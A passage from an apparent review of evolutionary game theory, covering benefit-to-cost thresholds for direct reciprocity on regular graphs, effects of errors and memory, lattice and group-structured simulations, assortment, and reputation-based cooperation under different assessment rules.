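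Repetition makes the most difference on dense graphs. Among 50 people with 30 neighbours each, no benefit is large enough to support one-shot helping, but memory-1 players need a benefit-to-cost ratio of only 2.24 to cooperate. With a better family of strategies, the threshold also depends less on the network. Among 50 people, going from ten neighbours each to a complete graph raises the reactive-1 threshold by 44% and the memory-1 threshold by 15%.

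A graph where each node has 30 neighbours is slightly better for cooperation than a complete graph of the same size, although both have negative τ. According to Sun and colleagues, any network with τ above 1 or below −(N − 1) has a lower threshold than the complete graph.

This widens the range of networks on which cooperation is possible. Allen and colleagues found that τ was positive on 71% of 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 individuals. On the rest, selection never favours one-shot cooperation, but repeated games can still support cooperation if τ is below −L. Very small groups may not meet this condition. On a complete graph of six people, τ is −5, and no ratio is high enough for reactive-1 strategies. With seven people, the threshold is 29. Memory-1 strategies can succeed in a group of only four, where they need a ratio of 7.2.

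Triangles in a regular graph make no difference to any of these thresholds, because the graph affects them only through σ.

The required ratio depends on the update rule. With the birth-death σ from *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, the calculation above gives a ratio of 5.55 for reactive-1 strategies and 2.30 for memory-1 strategies in a population of 50, however many neighbours each person has.

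### Short games and mistakes

For games that end, the same calculation gives the eight reactive-1 strategies

L = 2/w² + 2w + 2w² − 1

if nobody makes mistakes. In the last column of the next table, 1% of moves after the first round go wrong:

| w | Tit-for-tat and always refuse only | Reactive-1, no errors | Reactive-1, 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 199 | 207 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
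| 0.9 | 1.22 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 5.0 | 35.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | infinite |

Most of the gain from repetition comes in about the first ten rounds. With 1% errors, much longer games are harmful, and in endless games any nonzero error rate makes L infinite. The threshold on a network is then τ, so repetition no longer gives deterministic reactive-1 strategies an advantage over one-shot helpers.

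The reason is that mistakes eventually erase the effect of the first move. Without errors, two tit-for-tat players who start by helping keep helping forever, while two who start by refusing never help. With errors, both pairs help half the time, as do two anti-tit-for-tat players. Only the unconditional strategies still differ in how much they help their own kind, and between those W equals V, as in the one-shot game.

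Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, found the same weakness in well-mixed populations. In endless games with errors, unconditional defection was the most common of the four deterministic reactive rules under weak selection, whatever the cost of helping, and it remained the most common under stronger selection. In one calculation for 100 players with an error rate of 1%, the population spent 61.9% of the time in unconditional defection. A lone tit-for-tat player had a 1.3% chance of taking over a population of defectors, compared with 1% under neutral drift. But unconditional helpers easily replaced tit-for-tat, and defectors then replaced the helpers.

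Remembering their own last move lets players repair mistakes. Suppose two players of win-stay, lose-shift are cooperating and one refuses by accident. The victim does badly and switches to refusing, while the other player does well and refuses again. Both then do badly, so both switch back to helping. Baek and colleagues found that when the cost of helping was low, win-stay, lose-shift was the most common of the 16 memory-1 rules, with a share of 26.0% against 10.9% for unconditional defection. When the cost was more than half the benefit, defectors could invade. In one example with a cost that high, unconditional defection had a share of 26.6% and win-stay, lose-shift had 7.8%.

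### Longer memories and random responses

Sun and colleagues found that longer memory lowers L further when games are long, because players can recognize patterns in a partner's behaviour and tell a mistake from exploitation. This advantage shrinks in short games because there is little history to remember. Memory-n strategies, which also take a player's own moves into account, had the lower L when errors were rare and games long, but reactive-n strategies did better when errors were common or games short.

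In the repeated-game simulations in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, populations also cooperated more when players could remember more rounds. The effect was smaller when players remembered only how often each side had cooperated, and not in which order.

This seems to conflict with a well-known 2012 theorem by Press and Dyson. The Max Planck Society's *Players Can Succeed with Less Memory in Game Settings* (2025) describes their finding that remembering more than one's opponent gives no strategic edge. The theorem is about a contest between two given players. In an evolving population, a strategy also has to do well with copies of itself and against every other strategy that appears, and two players with long memories can both use a long history.

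The evidence on stochastic strategies is less clear. Sun and colleagues found that deterministic strategies generally sustain cooperation better. In endless reactive-1 games without errors, L rises from 5 for deterministic strategies to about 9 when players draw their two probabilities of helping at random between 0 and 1. However, introducing very rare errors makes the deterministic value infinite but barely changes the stochastic one. Baek and colleagues found more cooperation among stochastic than among deterministic reactive strategies when the cost of helping was low, because random responses make generous tit-for-tat possible. Among memory-1 strategies, randomness did not help at low costs, since the deterministic win-stay, lose-shift already worked well. The value of randomness therefore depends on whether players can recover from mistakes without it.

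### How much the choice of family matters

L depends on which strategies are included. Under weak selection, the population spends nearly the same amount of time on every strategy, so an implausible one such as anti-tit-for-tat counts as much as tit-for-tat. If we remove the two versions of anti-tit-for-tat from the reactive-1 family, L for endless error-free games falls from 5 to 2.6, and the threshold on a large graph with four neighbours each falls from 2.33 to 1.73. If the only strategies left are unconditional defection and tit-for-tat with a cooperative first move, L is 1 and any benefit larger than the cost is enough.

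The same applies to how players draw new stochastic strategies. Baek and colleagues compared drawing evenly from all probabilities with drawing mostly from near 0 and 1. With an error rate of 1%, drawing mostly from near 0 and 1 raised cooperation slightly for most values of the cost. With an error rate of 0.01%, it could raise cooperation dramatically, especially at intermediate costs. Comparisons of L between families are therefore informative about memory or randomness only if the rules for drawing strategies are plausible.

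Stronger selection removes the equal weighting, because strategies that do badly soon disappear and the few that do well can dominate the population for a long time. In Nowak's simulations of well-mixed populations, cooperation stayed high at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.003, far below the memory-1 value of 2.21. The two results do not contradict each other, because his simulations had stronger selection and players who could remember two rounds and tried new strategies more often. But they mean that L is a poor guide to the lowest ratio at which people could sustain cooperation.

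L also does not measure the expected level of cooperation. Just above the threshold, weak selection pushes the share of helpful moves only slightly above one half. Ranking families of strategies by L therefore has the same weakness that *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* identifies in ranking networks by their critical ratios.

Rare exploration may be the least realistic assumption for human behaviour. McAvoy and Wakeley note that people can try new behaviours frequently, and that even a low rate may be too high for the approximation if two strategies can coexist, because the highest permissible rate then falls exponentially with population size. In their model of producers and non-producers of a social good, the mutation rate changed how strongly selection favoured producers, and sometimes whether it favoured them at all. Simulations with stronger selection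 gave qualitatively similar results. The relation between σ and τ used here holds for rare exploration, so frequent experimentation could change both L and the network's contribution to the threshold.

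## Simulations of direct reciprocity on lattices and with assortment

The thresholds for tit-for-tat on regular graphs assume that payoffs only slightly affect who reproduces. Early simulations did not make this assumption. *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population* (Nakamaru, Matsuda and Iwasa, 1997) simulated tit-for-tat players and unconditional defectors placed at random on a ring of 500 sites. In each round, two helpers got 3 each, two defectors got 1 each, and a defector who met a helper got 5 while the helper got 0. Players with higher total scores died less often, and a copy of a random neighbour filled each empty site.

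The ring soon consisted of long runs of one strategy or the other, and only the borders between them could move. If games continue with probability w = 0.8, they last five rounds on average. The tit-for-tat player at the end of a run then scores 15 with its tit-for-tat neighbor and 4 with the defector on its other side, for a total of 19. The defector across the border scores 14. In the model, the defector's death rate is therefore about 22% higher, so the run of tit-for-tat players tends to grow.

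The border moves in favour of tit-for-tat whenever w exceeds 0.6. In the simulations, tit-for-tat took over above that value and defectors took over below it, whether tit-for-tat began with 10% of the sites or 90%. In a well-mixed population with the same payoffs, the starting share matters. Tit-for-tat can resist defectors when it is common if w exceeds 0.5, but it can never invade when rare. The ring therefore helps tit-for-tat when it is rare but hurts it slightly when it is common. At w = 0.8, Nakamaru and colleagues' formula gives a lone tit-for-tat player about a 12% chance of founding a lineage that survives on a very long ring.

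For the donation game, the same border calculation gives the condition b/c > (2 − w)/w. This is also the weak-selection condition for a large ring under birth-death updating. Here it holds however strongly scores affect survival, because the outcome depends only on which of the two scores at the border is higher.

### Clustering against spite

On a ring, reciprocators end up beside each other, which helps them, but a player who lowers a neighbour's score also makes that neighbour more likely to die, and may then fill the empty site. Nakamaru and colleagues call behaviour that profits in this way spiteful. Their biological example is a strain of bacteria that makes a toxin it is immune to. The toxin slows the strain's own growth but kills its neighbours.

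To separate the two effects, they calculated what would happen if everyone were reshuffled after each replacement. Reshuffling destroys the clusters but leaves the advantage of killing a neighbour. The table gives the continuation probability that tit-for-tat needs in each case:

| Population | To resist rare defectors | To invade when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 0.50 | impossible |
| Ring, reshuffled | 0.78 | impossible |
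| Ring | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Eight neighbours, reshuffled | 0.58 | impossible |
| Eight neighbours, pair approximation | 0.49 | 0.77 |

On the ring, spite alone raises the first requirement from 0.50 to 0.78, and clustering then lowers it to 0.60. With eight neighbours, spite matters less because a player who exploits a neighbour has only a one-in-eight chance of taking that neighbour's site.

The last two rows describe a square lattice on which diagonal neighbours also count. The outcome on this lattice can depend on how common tit-for-tat is at the start. On a 100 × 100 lattice with w = 0.6, tit-for-tat won all 50 runs when it began with 70% or 90% of the sites, and lost when it began with half or fewer. Rare reciprocators could invade once w exceeded about 0.7, close to the value from pair approximation.

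This dependence on the starting point is partly an effect of the lattice's size, because a small population can get stuck where an infinite one would not. Nakamaru and colleagues note that an infinite lattice would always contain some regions full of reciprocators and others full of defectors. The movement of the borders between those regions would decide the outcome, as it does on a ring.

### Scores that affect reproduction

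In 1998 Nakamaru, Nogami and Iwasa studied the fertility version, in which players die at random and the neighbours' scores determine who takes the empty site. This is death-birth updating, which removes most of the reward for spite because a defector usually competes for an empty site with players it has never exploited.

The difference is large. If fertility rises exponentially with score, the border on a ring moves in favour of tit-for-tat when

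(1 − w)(T − S) < 3(R − P)

where R is the payoff for mutual help, P for mutual refusal, T for defecting on a helper and S for helping a defector. In the survival version the factor 3 is missing. With the payoffs above, the left side is 5(1 − w) and the right side is 6, so tit-for-tat spreads even if every game lasts a single round. In the donation game the condition becomes b/c > (4 − w)/(2 + w), again the weak-selection result for a large ring.

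So on a ring, strong selection leaves both thresholds where they were. What can upset them is a third strategy.

### More strategies on a lattice

As in a well-mixed population, unconditional helpers can spread by chance among tit-for-tat players. Defectors then exploit and replace the helpers, and tit-for-tat players replace the defectors. On a lattice, the three strategies can follow one another across the grid, so all of them persist even though each can be displaced at any site.

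In *Spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with three strategies and external constraints*, Szabó and colleagues (2000) studied this contest on lattices of one, two and three dimensions. Players copied a neighbour who earned more, and an external constraint forced them to cooperate with a certain probability. Forcing more cooperation did not always increase cooperation overall, because defectors exploit unconditional cooperators. When strategies beat each other in a cycle like this, supporting one tends to benefit the strategy that exploits it.

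Brauchli, Killingback and Doebeli (1999), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured populations*, let every stochastic memory-one strategy compete on a lattice and in a randomly mixed population. The lattice produced more cooperation and far less erratic evolution. Win-stay, lose-shift and more generous versions of it did particularly well. Defectors can exploit these strategies, because a player who switches after every bad result keeps returning to cooperation. This matters less in a cluster, because most partners play the same strategy and recovering from mistakes is more valuable.

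Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity*, used simpler strategies with two probabilities of helping, one for after the partner helped and one for after the partner refused. They drew both at random for each of 10,000 players on a square lattice, where each player had four neighbours. Players then copied neighbours by pairwise comparison. In the hardest case on their main grid of payoffs, a donation game with b/c = 2, almost everyone ended up cooperating. Defectors gained ground at first, but players who nearly always returned help and rarely helped a defector then formed clusters that spread over the lattice.

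A ratio of 2 is well below what unconditional helpers would need with four neighbours, even under death-birth updating. But the study compares its results with a well-mixed population playing the game once, so we can't tell how much of the cooperation came from the lattice and how much from memory. In the snowdrift game, where mutual refusal is the worst outcome, Miyaji and colleagues found that cooperation and payoffs on random regular graphs fell as the number of neighbours increased.

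An extortionate strategy helps just often enough to make it worthwhile for the partner to keep helping, while taking a larger share of the gains. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, found that how extortion fares in space depends on how players revise their strategies. When players imitated neighbours, or when strategies spread by birth-death updating, the results were much as in earlier work, with extortion able to help cooperation get started but not to last.

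When players instead switched to whichever strategy would give a higher payoff against their current neighbours, cooperators surprisingly survived even when the temptation to defect was very high. An extortioner gets nothing from a defector or another extortioner, so extortioners can appear among defectors at no disadvantage. Once they are there, the best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate, because the extortioner gives something back, and this lets cooperation enter a population of defectors.

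### Indirect invasions

Game theorists call this kind of route an indirect invasion. A first mutant does exactly as well as the residents and spreads by chance. Its presence then gives a second mutant an advantage it could not have had alone. In the standard example, unconditional helpers spread among tit-for-tat players, which then allows defectors to invade.

*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proved that no reciprocating strategy avoids such an opening if the repeated game is likely enough to continue. Under that condition, every equilibrium has some neutral mutant that can drift in and allow another strategy to invade.

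Populations can move from defection to cooperation as well as the reverse. Suppose everyone defects. Suspicious tit-for-tat refuses to help in the first round and then copies its partner, so among defectors it always defects too. If it becomes common enough, a strategy that helps in the first two rounds and then copies its partner can invade. The invader loses c in the first round against suspicious tit-for-tat, but both players help from the second round on.

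With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.75 (an average of four rounds per game), defectors can invade a population of tit-for-tat players once drift has raised the share of unconditional helpers above 56%. In a population of defectors, the strategy that helps twice can invade once suspicious tit-for-tat has drifted above 26%. These are only two of many routes between defection and cooperation, so the percentages don't show whether a population spends more time cooperating or defecting.

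Finding that out requires a simulation in which any route can turn up. Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, allowed every strategy that a finite automaton can carry out. An automaton is a list of states, each of which specifies a move and which state comes next, depending on whether the partner helps or refuses. Always defect needs one state, tit-for-tat needs two, and there is no upper limit on the number of states.

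*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes such a simulation in detail. It starts with everyone defecting. In each generation, players meet in random pairs, and their chance of leaving offspring is proportional to their payoff. A mutation adds a state to a player's automaton, deletes one, changes the move in a state or redirects a transition. Mutations can therefore eventually turn any automaton into any other, but the mutants that appear soonest are similar to the current strategies.

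In populations of 512 and 1,024, with a mutation probability of 1 in 10,000, cooperation repeatedly rose and collapsed. This happened even though the payoffs were equivalent to a donation game with b/c = 3, which is well above every threshold except dominance for tit-for-tat against defectors in a large well-mixed population. With w = 0.75, as in these simulations, those thresholds are all 2 or less.

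The 2012 study found the same oscillations without population structure, with defection substantially more frequent than cooperation. That conclusion now looks too general, because Nowak's 2026 simulations sustained high cooperation in large well-mixed populations when games were very long and new strategies appeared more often. García and van Veelen had themselves argued that the level of cooperation depends more on how players explore new strategies than on how sophisticated those strategies are. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* likewise makes an unbiased set of strategies its first principle for modelling repeated games.

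### A little assortment

Van Veelen and colleagues then added population structure in its simplest form, a single number r. With probability r, a player meets someone with the same strategy, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. *Repeated games with partner choice* defines r as the chance that a player with a given strategy meets another player with that strategy, minus the chance that a player with a different strategy does. A well-mixed population has r = 0.

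With only a small amount of assortment, van Veelen and colleagues found high levels of cooperation, sustained by conditional strategies. A short calculation suggests why so little is enough. A rare tit-for-tat player among defectors meets another reciprocator with probability r and gains (b − c)/(1 − w). Otherwise she helps a defector once and loses c. She does better than the defectors, who earn nothing, when

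b/c > w + (1 − w)/r

If b/c is 3, defection is unstable when r exceeds 1/3 in a game played once, 0.2 in a game that lasts two rounds on average, and 0.048 in one that lasts ten. A population that has fallen into defection can then leave it without waiting for a neutral mutant to spread by drift.

Assortment also makes cooperation harder to undermine, because defectors sometimes meet each other. In two-round games, rare defectors can invade a population of tit-for-tat players and unconditional helpers once the helpers exceed 33% of the population if r is 0, or 67% if r is 0.2. In ten-round games, increasing r from 0 to 0.05 raises this threshold only from 63% to 67%. When games are long and assortment is slight, assortment therefore mainly helps populations escape defection, rather than protecting cooperation.

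Julian García summed up the recipe for human cooperation as "a bit of structure and a lot of repetition" in a Max Planck Society summary, *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012). But if assortment is strong, too much repetition can reduce cooperation, because reciprocity can protect uncooperative as well as cooperative behaviour.

For example, let r = 0.4, b = 3 and c = 1. In a one-shot game, unconditional helpers beat defectors because rb > c. Now suppose the game is very long and the residents help each other only in every second round, and never again help anyone who departs from this pattern. They earn an average of 1 per round. A mutant that helps its own kind in every round, and stops helping residents once they refuse, earns 2 per round in 40% of its games and almost nothing in the rest. Its average is about 0.8, so it cannot invade, and the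 population continues to help in only half the rounds.

### Why k does not determine r

It is tempting to read r off a graph. On a large k-regular graph without selection, a cooperator's neighbour is more likely to cooperate than a defector's neighbour is, and the difference is 1/(k − 1). With three neighbours, then, r is one half. Putting this value into the formula above gives definite predictions, which we can compare with the weak-selection thresholds for the same graph:

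| Ratio b/c needed, k = 3 | Predicted from r = 1/2 | Death-birth | Imitation | Birth-death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional helpers, one round | 2 | 3 | 5 | none |
| Rare tit-for-tat players, two rounds on average | 1.5 | 1.86 | 2.33 | 4 |

The prediction is too low in every case, although the amount of clustering is the same under all three update rules. In the assortment model, players compete with the whole population, so r leaves out the local competition that cancels some or all of the benefit of clustering on a graph.

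Choosing a smaller r to allow for competition still doesn't reproduce all the thresholds. An r of one third gives the correct death-birth threshold of 3 for unconditional helpers, but it gives rare tit-for-tat players a threshold of 2 instead of 1.86. Under birth-death updating, unconditional helpers never succeed, which corresponds to r = 0. With r = 0, rare tit-for-tat players should never succeed either, but they do when b/c exceeds 4.

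The 2012 results therefore show the effect repetition and assortment can have together when competition is global, but they don't give the level of cooperation on a ring or a lattice. Models of group selection commonly make the same simplification. *The cancellation effect at the group level* points out that in the existing models, every group competes equally with every other.

Assortment can arise without a fixed network. In *Repeated games with partner choice*, players can leave a partner who defects. Cooperators stay together, so defectors looking for a new partner mostly find other defectors.

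### Separate groups

*Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) compares a structured population with a well-mixed one of the same size and with the same available strategies. The structured population has 120 players divided into equal groups. Each player plays an infinitely repeated donation game with every other member of their group, using one of the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies and making rare mistakes. Players mostly imitate members of their own group and occasionally imitate outsiders, and new strategies appear even less often than players imitate outsiders.

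The graph of who plays whom is also regular, since everyone in a group of N has N − 1 partners. But it is disconnected, and all of a player's partners also play one another.

Whether the groups helped depended on the benefit of cooperation. With c = 1 and b = 1.5, splitting the population into pairs raised cooperation. With b = 3 it lowered cooperation, and with b = 6 everyone cooperated either way. To see why, Murase and colleagues repeated the analysis with five representative strategies. The table gives the share of time that the population spent with each. The last column estimates the overall share of helpful moves, given how often players of each strategy help their own kind:

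| Benefit and population | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Help only after mutual refusal | Always help | Helpful moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1.5, pairs | 51% | 26% | 8% | 11% | 4% | about 30% |
| b = 1.5, well-mixed | 84% | 8% | 2% | 4% | 2% | about 10% |
| b = 3, pairs | 43% | 22% | 15% | 17% | 4% | about 40% |
| b = 3, well-mixed | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | about 100% |

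At the low benefit, pairs help cooperation by making it easier for tit-for-tat to invade. In an endless game, a tit-for-tat player earns the same as the defector she is paired with, so her strategy has an even chance of taking over the pair. Two tit-for-tat players then earn more than two defectors, and players in other pairs start to copy them. A single tit-for-tat player has a 46% chance of taking over a population of defecting pairs, compared with 18% in the well-mixed population.

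At b = 3, a well-mixed population settles on win-stay, lose-shift, but grouping players in pairs makes that strategy vulnerable to one that helps only after both players have refused. Against win-stay, lose-shift, this mutant earns 1.67 per round and leaves its partner with 0.33, whereas two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 2 each. In a large well-mixed population, a lone mutant therefore earns less than the residents and soon disappears. In a pair, it competes mainly with the partner it exploits, so it takes over the pair. Pairs of mutants earn less than pairs of win-stay, lose-shift players, so outsiders are slower to copy them, but at any benefit below 5 this disadvantage is too small to offset the mutants' success within pairs.

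This is a more extreme form of the spite that Nakamaru and colleagues found on the ring. In a pair, a player competes most of the time with the same person she exploits.

The results also depend on how quickly strategies spread between groups. If a new strategy can appear before the last one has reached every group or died out, different pairs can use different strategies at the same time. In simulations with 100 pairs and about one new strategy per hundred imitations of outsiders, players helped in about half of all moves, almost regardless of the benefit. In a well-mixed population of 200, cooperation still ranged from almost none at low benefits to nearly complete at intermediate and high ones. Among the pairs, cooperation fell below one half when new strategies appeared more than about once per ten imitations of outsiders.

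## Reputation on regular graphs and the rules for judging others

A tit-for-tat player refuses to help a neighbour after he has failed to help her, but a discriminator can refuse before that because she knows how he has treated other people. In the simplest model, the discriminator's payoff table is the tit-for-tat table multiplied by 1 − w, with w then replaced by q, the chance of knowing a neighbour's reputation. The correction H for local competition is a weighted sum of the same payoffs, so it is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels from every comparison. The thresholds that Ohtsuki and Nowak derived for tit-for-tat therefore also hold for discriminators, with q in place of w.

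Take three neighbours, q = 0.5 and death-birth updating. H is then

[4(b − c) − 0.5c − 0.5b]/4 = (3.5b − 4.5c)/4

A single discriminator is advantageous if discriminators do better than defectors while making up one third of the population:

(b − c) + 2(H − 0.5c) > 0.5b − H

Substituting H gives 3.125b > 5.375c, so b/c must exceed 1.72. The threshold is 3.25 under birth-death updating and 4 in a well-mixed population.

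The same formulas show how many reputations people need to know at a given benefit. For b/c = 3, q has to exceed:

| Population | Stable | Advantageous | Dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4, death-birth | 12% | 19% | 29% |
| k = 10, death-birth | 26% | 46% | 76% |
| k = 100, death-birth | 33% | 59% | 98% |
| k = 4, birth-death | 40% | 55% | 67% |
| k = 10, birth-death | 36% | 58% | 83% |
| k = 100, birth-death | 34% | 60% | 98% |
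| Well-mixed | 33% | 60% | never |

Under death-birth updating, discriminators with four neighbours each can resist defectors if they know roughly one reputation in eight. The calculation assumes that q, the probability of knowing someone's reputation, does not depend on k, the number of neighbours. If people with many neighbours know less about each of them, large neighbourhoods are worse for cooperation than the thresholds imply.

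### When discriminators look bad

The simplest model also assumes that discriminators always look good to one another. Suppose instead that a discriminator looks good to another with probability g, and a defector looks good to a discriminator with probability d. The payoffs become:

| | Partner discriminates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Discriminate** | g(b − c) | −dc |
| **Always defect** | db | 0 |

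Dividing every entry by g gives back the simple model, with 1 − d/g in place of q. The thresholds therefore depend on how much better discriminators look than defectors. If discriminators look good 80% of the time and defectors 20%, the thresholds are those for q = 0.75. If both look good equally often, reputation is useless and discriminators need the same benefit as unconditional helpers.

This substitution is only approximate on a graph, because g and d depend on whom people have been dealing with. They also depend on the assessment rule. Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks*, compared four rules:

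| What the donor does | Shunning | Image scoring | Stern judging | Simple standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | bad | good | bad | good |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | bad | good | good |

All four rules are the same for donors who meet good recipients. Under shunning, a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whether they help or refuse, while under simple standing they get a good one either way. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation. Under stern judging, donors get a good reputation for refusing a bad recipient and a bad one for helping.

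Under public judgement, everyone shares the same opinions. Discriminators and defectors both refuse bad recipients, so their reputations can differ only because of how they treat good ones. In a population of discriminators where a share g looks good, a discriminator's chance of looking good exceeds a rare defector's chance, d, by g times the reliability of judgements about good recipients. That reliability is 0.96 if 1% of actions and 1% of assessments go wrong in either direction, so 1 − d/g is 0.96 whichever rule people use. Against defectors alone, all four rules should therefore work almost equally well, and k should hardly matter. Under pairwise comparison, the threshold for stability is 1.08 on a ring and 1.04 on a dense graph.

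### Four hundred players on a ring lattice

Sasaki and colleagues simulated 400 players on ring lattices, from k = 2 up to the complete graph. Each player used one of three strategies, which were about equally common at the start: always help, always refuse, or discriminate. In every period, each player acted once as donor to a random neighbour. Actions and assessments each went wrong 1% of the time.

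Players interacted only with their neighbours, but information about their actions reached the whole population. Under public judgement, one observer assessed each act and everyone adopted the verdict, even if it was mistaken. Under private judgement, every player saw every act and assessed it individually, and their mistakes were independent.

A generation lasted 50 or 1,000 periods, and everyone began it with a good reputation. At the end, each player compared total payoffs with one random neighbour and could copy that neighbour's strategy. Selection was strong, so a player had a 99% chance of copying a neighbour who had earned 5 more. Players switched to a random strategy 1% of the time.

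Without discriminators, cooperation stayed close to the level that random switching alone would produce, whatever the number of neighbours. This is what the theory predicts for pairwise comparison. With discriminators, the results depended on the assessment rule. In the longer runs they were:

| Rule | Public judgement | Private judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | very high cooperation at almost every k | nearly the same |
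| Stern judging | very high cooperation at almost every k | intermediate on a ring, almost none elsewhere |
| Image scoring | highest at about k = 64, then falling to zero | highest at a fairly small k, then falling |
| Shunning | intermediate | none, except on a ring |

These runs used a single high benefit, given as 5 times the cost in the paper's text and 15 times in a caption. In the shorter runs, b/c varied from 1 to 5. The paper is inconsistent about how k changes the smallest benefit needed, stating both that it rises as neighbours become fewer and that sparse networks make cooperation easier to establish. The longer runs give a clearer result. Under public judgement, k made little difference to cooperation under simple standing and stern judging, as the calculation above suggests.

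### Why shunning and image scoring fall short

Shunning can keep defectors out without producing much cooperation. A discriminator who meets someone with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation too, whatever she does, and so does the next person who deals with her. They can recover by helping someone with a good reputation, but such people become scarcer as bad reputations spread. Under public judgement, occasional mistaken approval keeps their number from falling to zero. With a 1% error rate, the share of discriminators with good reputations settles at about 34%. Defectors look good only about 1% of the time, so discriminators still do better, but they usually refuse to help each other.

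The decline is slow because everyone begins with a good reputation. In a population of discriminators, the average share with good reputations is about 68% over 50 periods and 36% over 1,000. Sasaki and colleagues similarly found that cooperation under shunning reached at most 60% in the shorter runs, which also included some defectors. A simulation with short generations can therefore greatly overstate how well shunning works.

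Image scoring withstands defectors but not unconditional helpers. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) gives two conditions for discrimination to be the best policy under public judgement. Helping a good recipient must improve the donor's reputation by enough to outweigh the cost of helping, and helping a bad recipient must not. Image scoring rewards both acts equally, so whenever it meets the first condition, it fails the second.

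Unconditional helpers replace discriminators, and defectors then replace the helpers. When Sasaki and colleagues left out the unconditional helpers, discriminators took over the whole population at every degree k, although cooperation was still only intermediate. With all three strategies present, sparse lattices developed clusters that followed one another round the ring, with discriminators replacing defectors to complete the cycle.

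These cycles kept cooperation higher than it would have been among discriminators alone, because the unconditional helpers never refused anyone. In the shorter runs with public judgement, cooperation reached about 80% at high benefits and intermediate k, although fewer than half of the players discriminated. As k rose further, the population approached a well-mixed one and cooperation disappeared, as it does in models of image scoring in infinite well-mixed populations.

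Private judgement made little difference to image scoring, because observers do not need an opinion of the recipient. Two people who see the same act therefore judge it the same way unless one makes a mistake.

### Why stern judging needs agreement

Under stern judging, an observer approves of an act if it matches her own opinion of the recipient. Two observers of the same act therefore agree about the donor if they already agreed about the recipient, and disagree otherwise. The exception is when one of them makes an assessment error, which happens in about 2% of cases. An error turns agreement into disagreement or the reverse, and only an error can bring their opinions back together.

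Agreement therefore falls towards the level expected by chance. If two players agree about everyone at the start, they agree about only 57% of people after 50 periods and about half after 1,000. Sasaki and colleagues found that discriminators split into two camps of about equal size, each thinking well of its own members and badly of the other's.

A discriminator then looks good to half of the population. A defector does too, because anyone who thinks badly of the recipient approves of the refusal to help. This makes d equal to g, and under pairwise comparison no benefit is large enough to sustain cooperation. By the same reasoning, stern judging might still sustain cooperation under death-birth updating if b/c exceeded k, but the simulations did not cover that case.

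Stern judging did better with few neighbours and short generations. In the 50-period runs, it produced almost full cooperation when the benefit was high and k was low. Short generations help because disagreement takes time to build up. Sasaki and colleagues don't explain why a low k helps, but one likely reason is that on a ring, half of a neighbour's acts are towards the judge herself, so she keeps correcting her opinion from her own experience.

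Shunning collapses much faster under private judgement. A donor looks good to an observer only if both think well of the recipient, since otherwise the donor refuses or the observer disapproves. If opinions are independent, each period roughly squares the share of people who look good. With 1% errors, that share falls from 100% to 98%, 94%, 87%, 75%, 55%, 30%, 10% and then 2% over successive periods. Observers in the simulations saw the same acts, so their opinions were not fully independent, but cooperation in the 50-period runs was still no higher than about 20%.

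The public version avoids this collapse because when someone is mistakenly judged good, everyone shares that opinion, and other players can restore their own reputations by helping that person. Under private judgement, usually only one player holds the mistaken good opinion, and that player soon revises it.

### Why simple standing survives

Under simple standing, an observer disapproves of a donor only for refusing to help someone the observer considers good. An observer who mistakenly thinks badly of a recipient will therefore approve of anything the donor does. A mistaken opinion causes trouble mainly when the donor holds it, because she then refuses to help someone others consider good. Even then, her next act of help restores her reputation with nearly everyone, so mistakes are repaired faster than they spread.

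Murase and Hilbe consider a large population in which everybody sees every act and judges it privately. They calculate that if 2% of assessments go wrong, people look good to about 96% of others. If one player considers someone good, the probability that another player does too is about 98%.

But disagreement gives donors a reason to help everyone. When errors are rare, a donor who thinks badly of a recipient has about a 50% chance of meeting an observer who disagrees. Refusing saves her c, but half of the time she loses a good reputation, which is worth b. If b/2 is greater than c, she does better by helping anyway. Discriminators are therefore stable under this form of private judgement only if b/c is between about 1 and 2.

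Above that range, unconditional helpers can invade, but this need not lead to defection. Sasaki and colleagues found that clusters of discriminators using simple standing lasted a long time on the ring lattices. Unconditional helpers sometimes replaced them, but defectors did not. Murase and Hilbe note that earlier models found a stable mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers when competing with defectors. Nobody has shown that such a mixture resists a wider range of strategies.

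### How much agreement is enough

Murase and Hilbe measure agreement by the chance, a, that someone whom one player considers good also looks good to another. Under stern judging, a donor who helps such a person wins the approval of observers who share her opinion and loses the approval of those who do not. If observers misjudge with probability μ, helping rather than refusing raises her chance of a good reputation by (1 − 2μ)(2a − 1). Since a good reputation is worth b, helping is worthwhile if

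b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(2a − 1)]

With full agreement, this is the threshold Glynatsi and colleagues found for public judgement when only assessment errors occur. For μ = 2%, the required ratio is 1.04 when a is 1, 1.3 when a is 0.9, 2.1 when a is 0.75 and 5.2 when a is 0.6. No benefit is large enough when a is 0.5, its value under stern judging when everyone observes the same acts but judges them privately.

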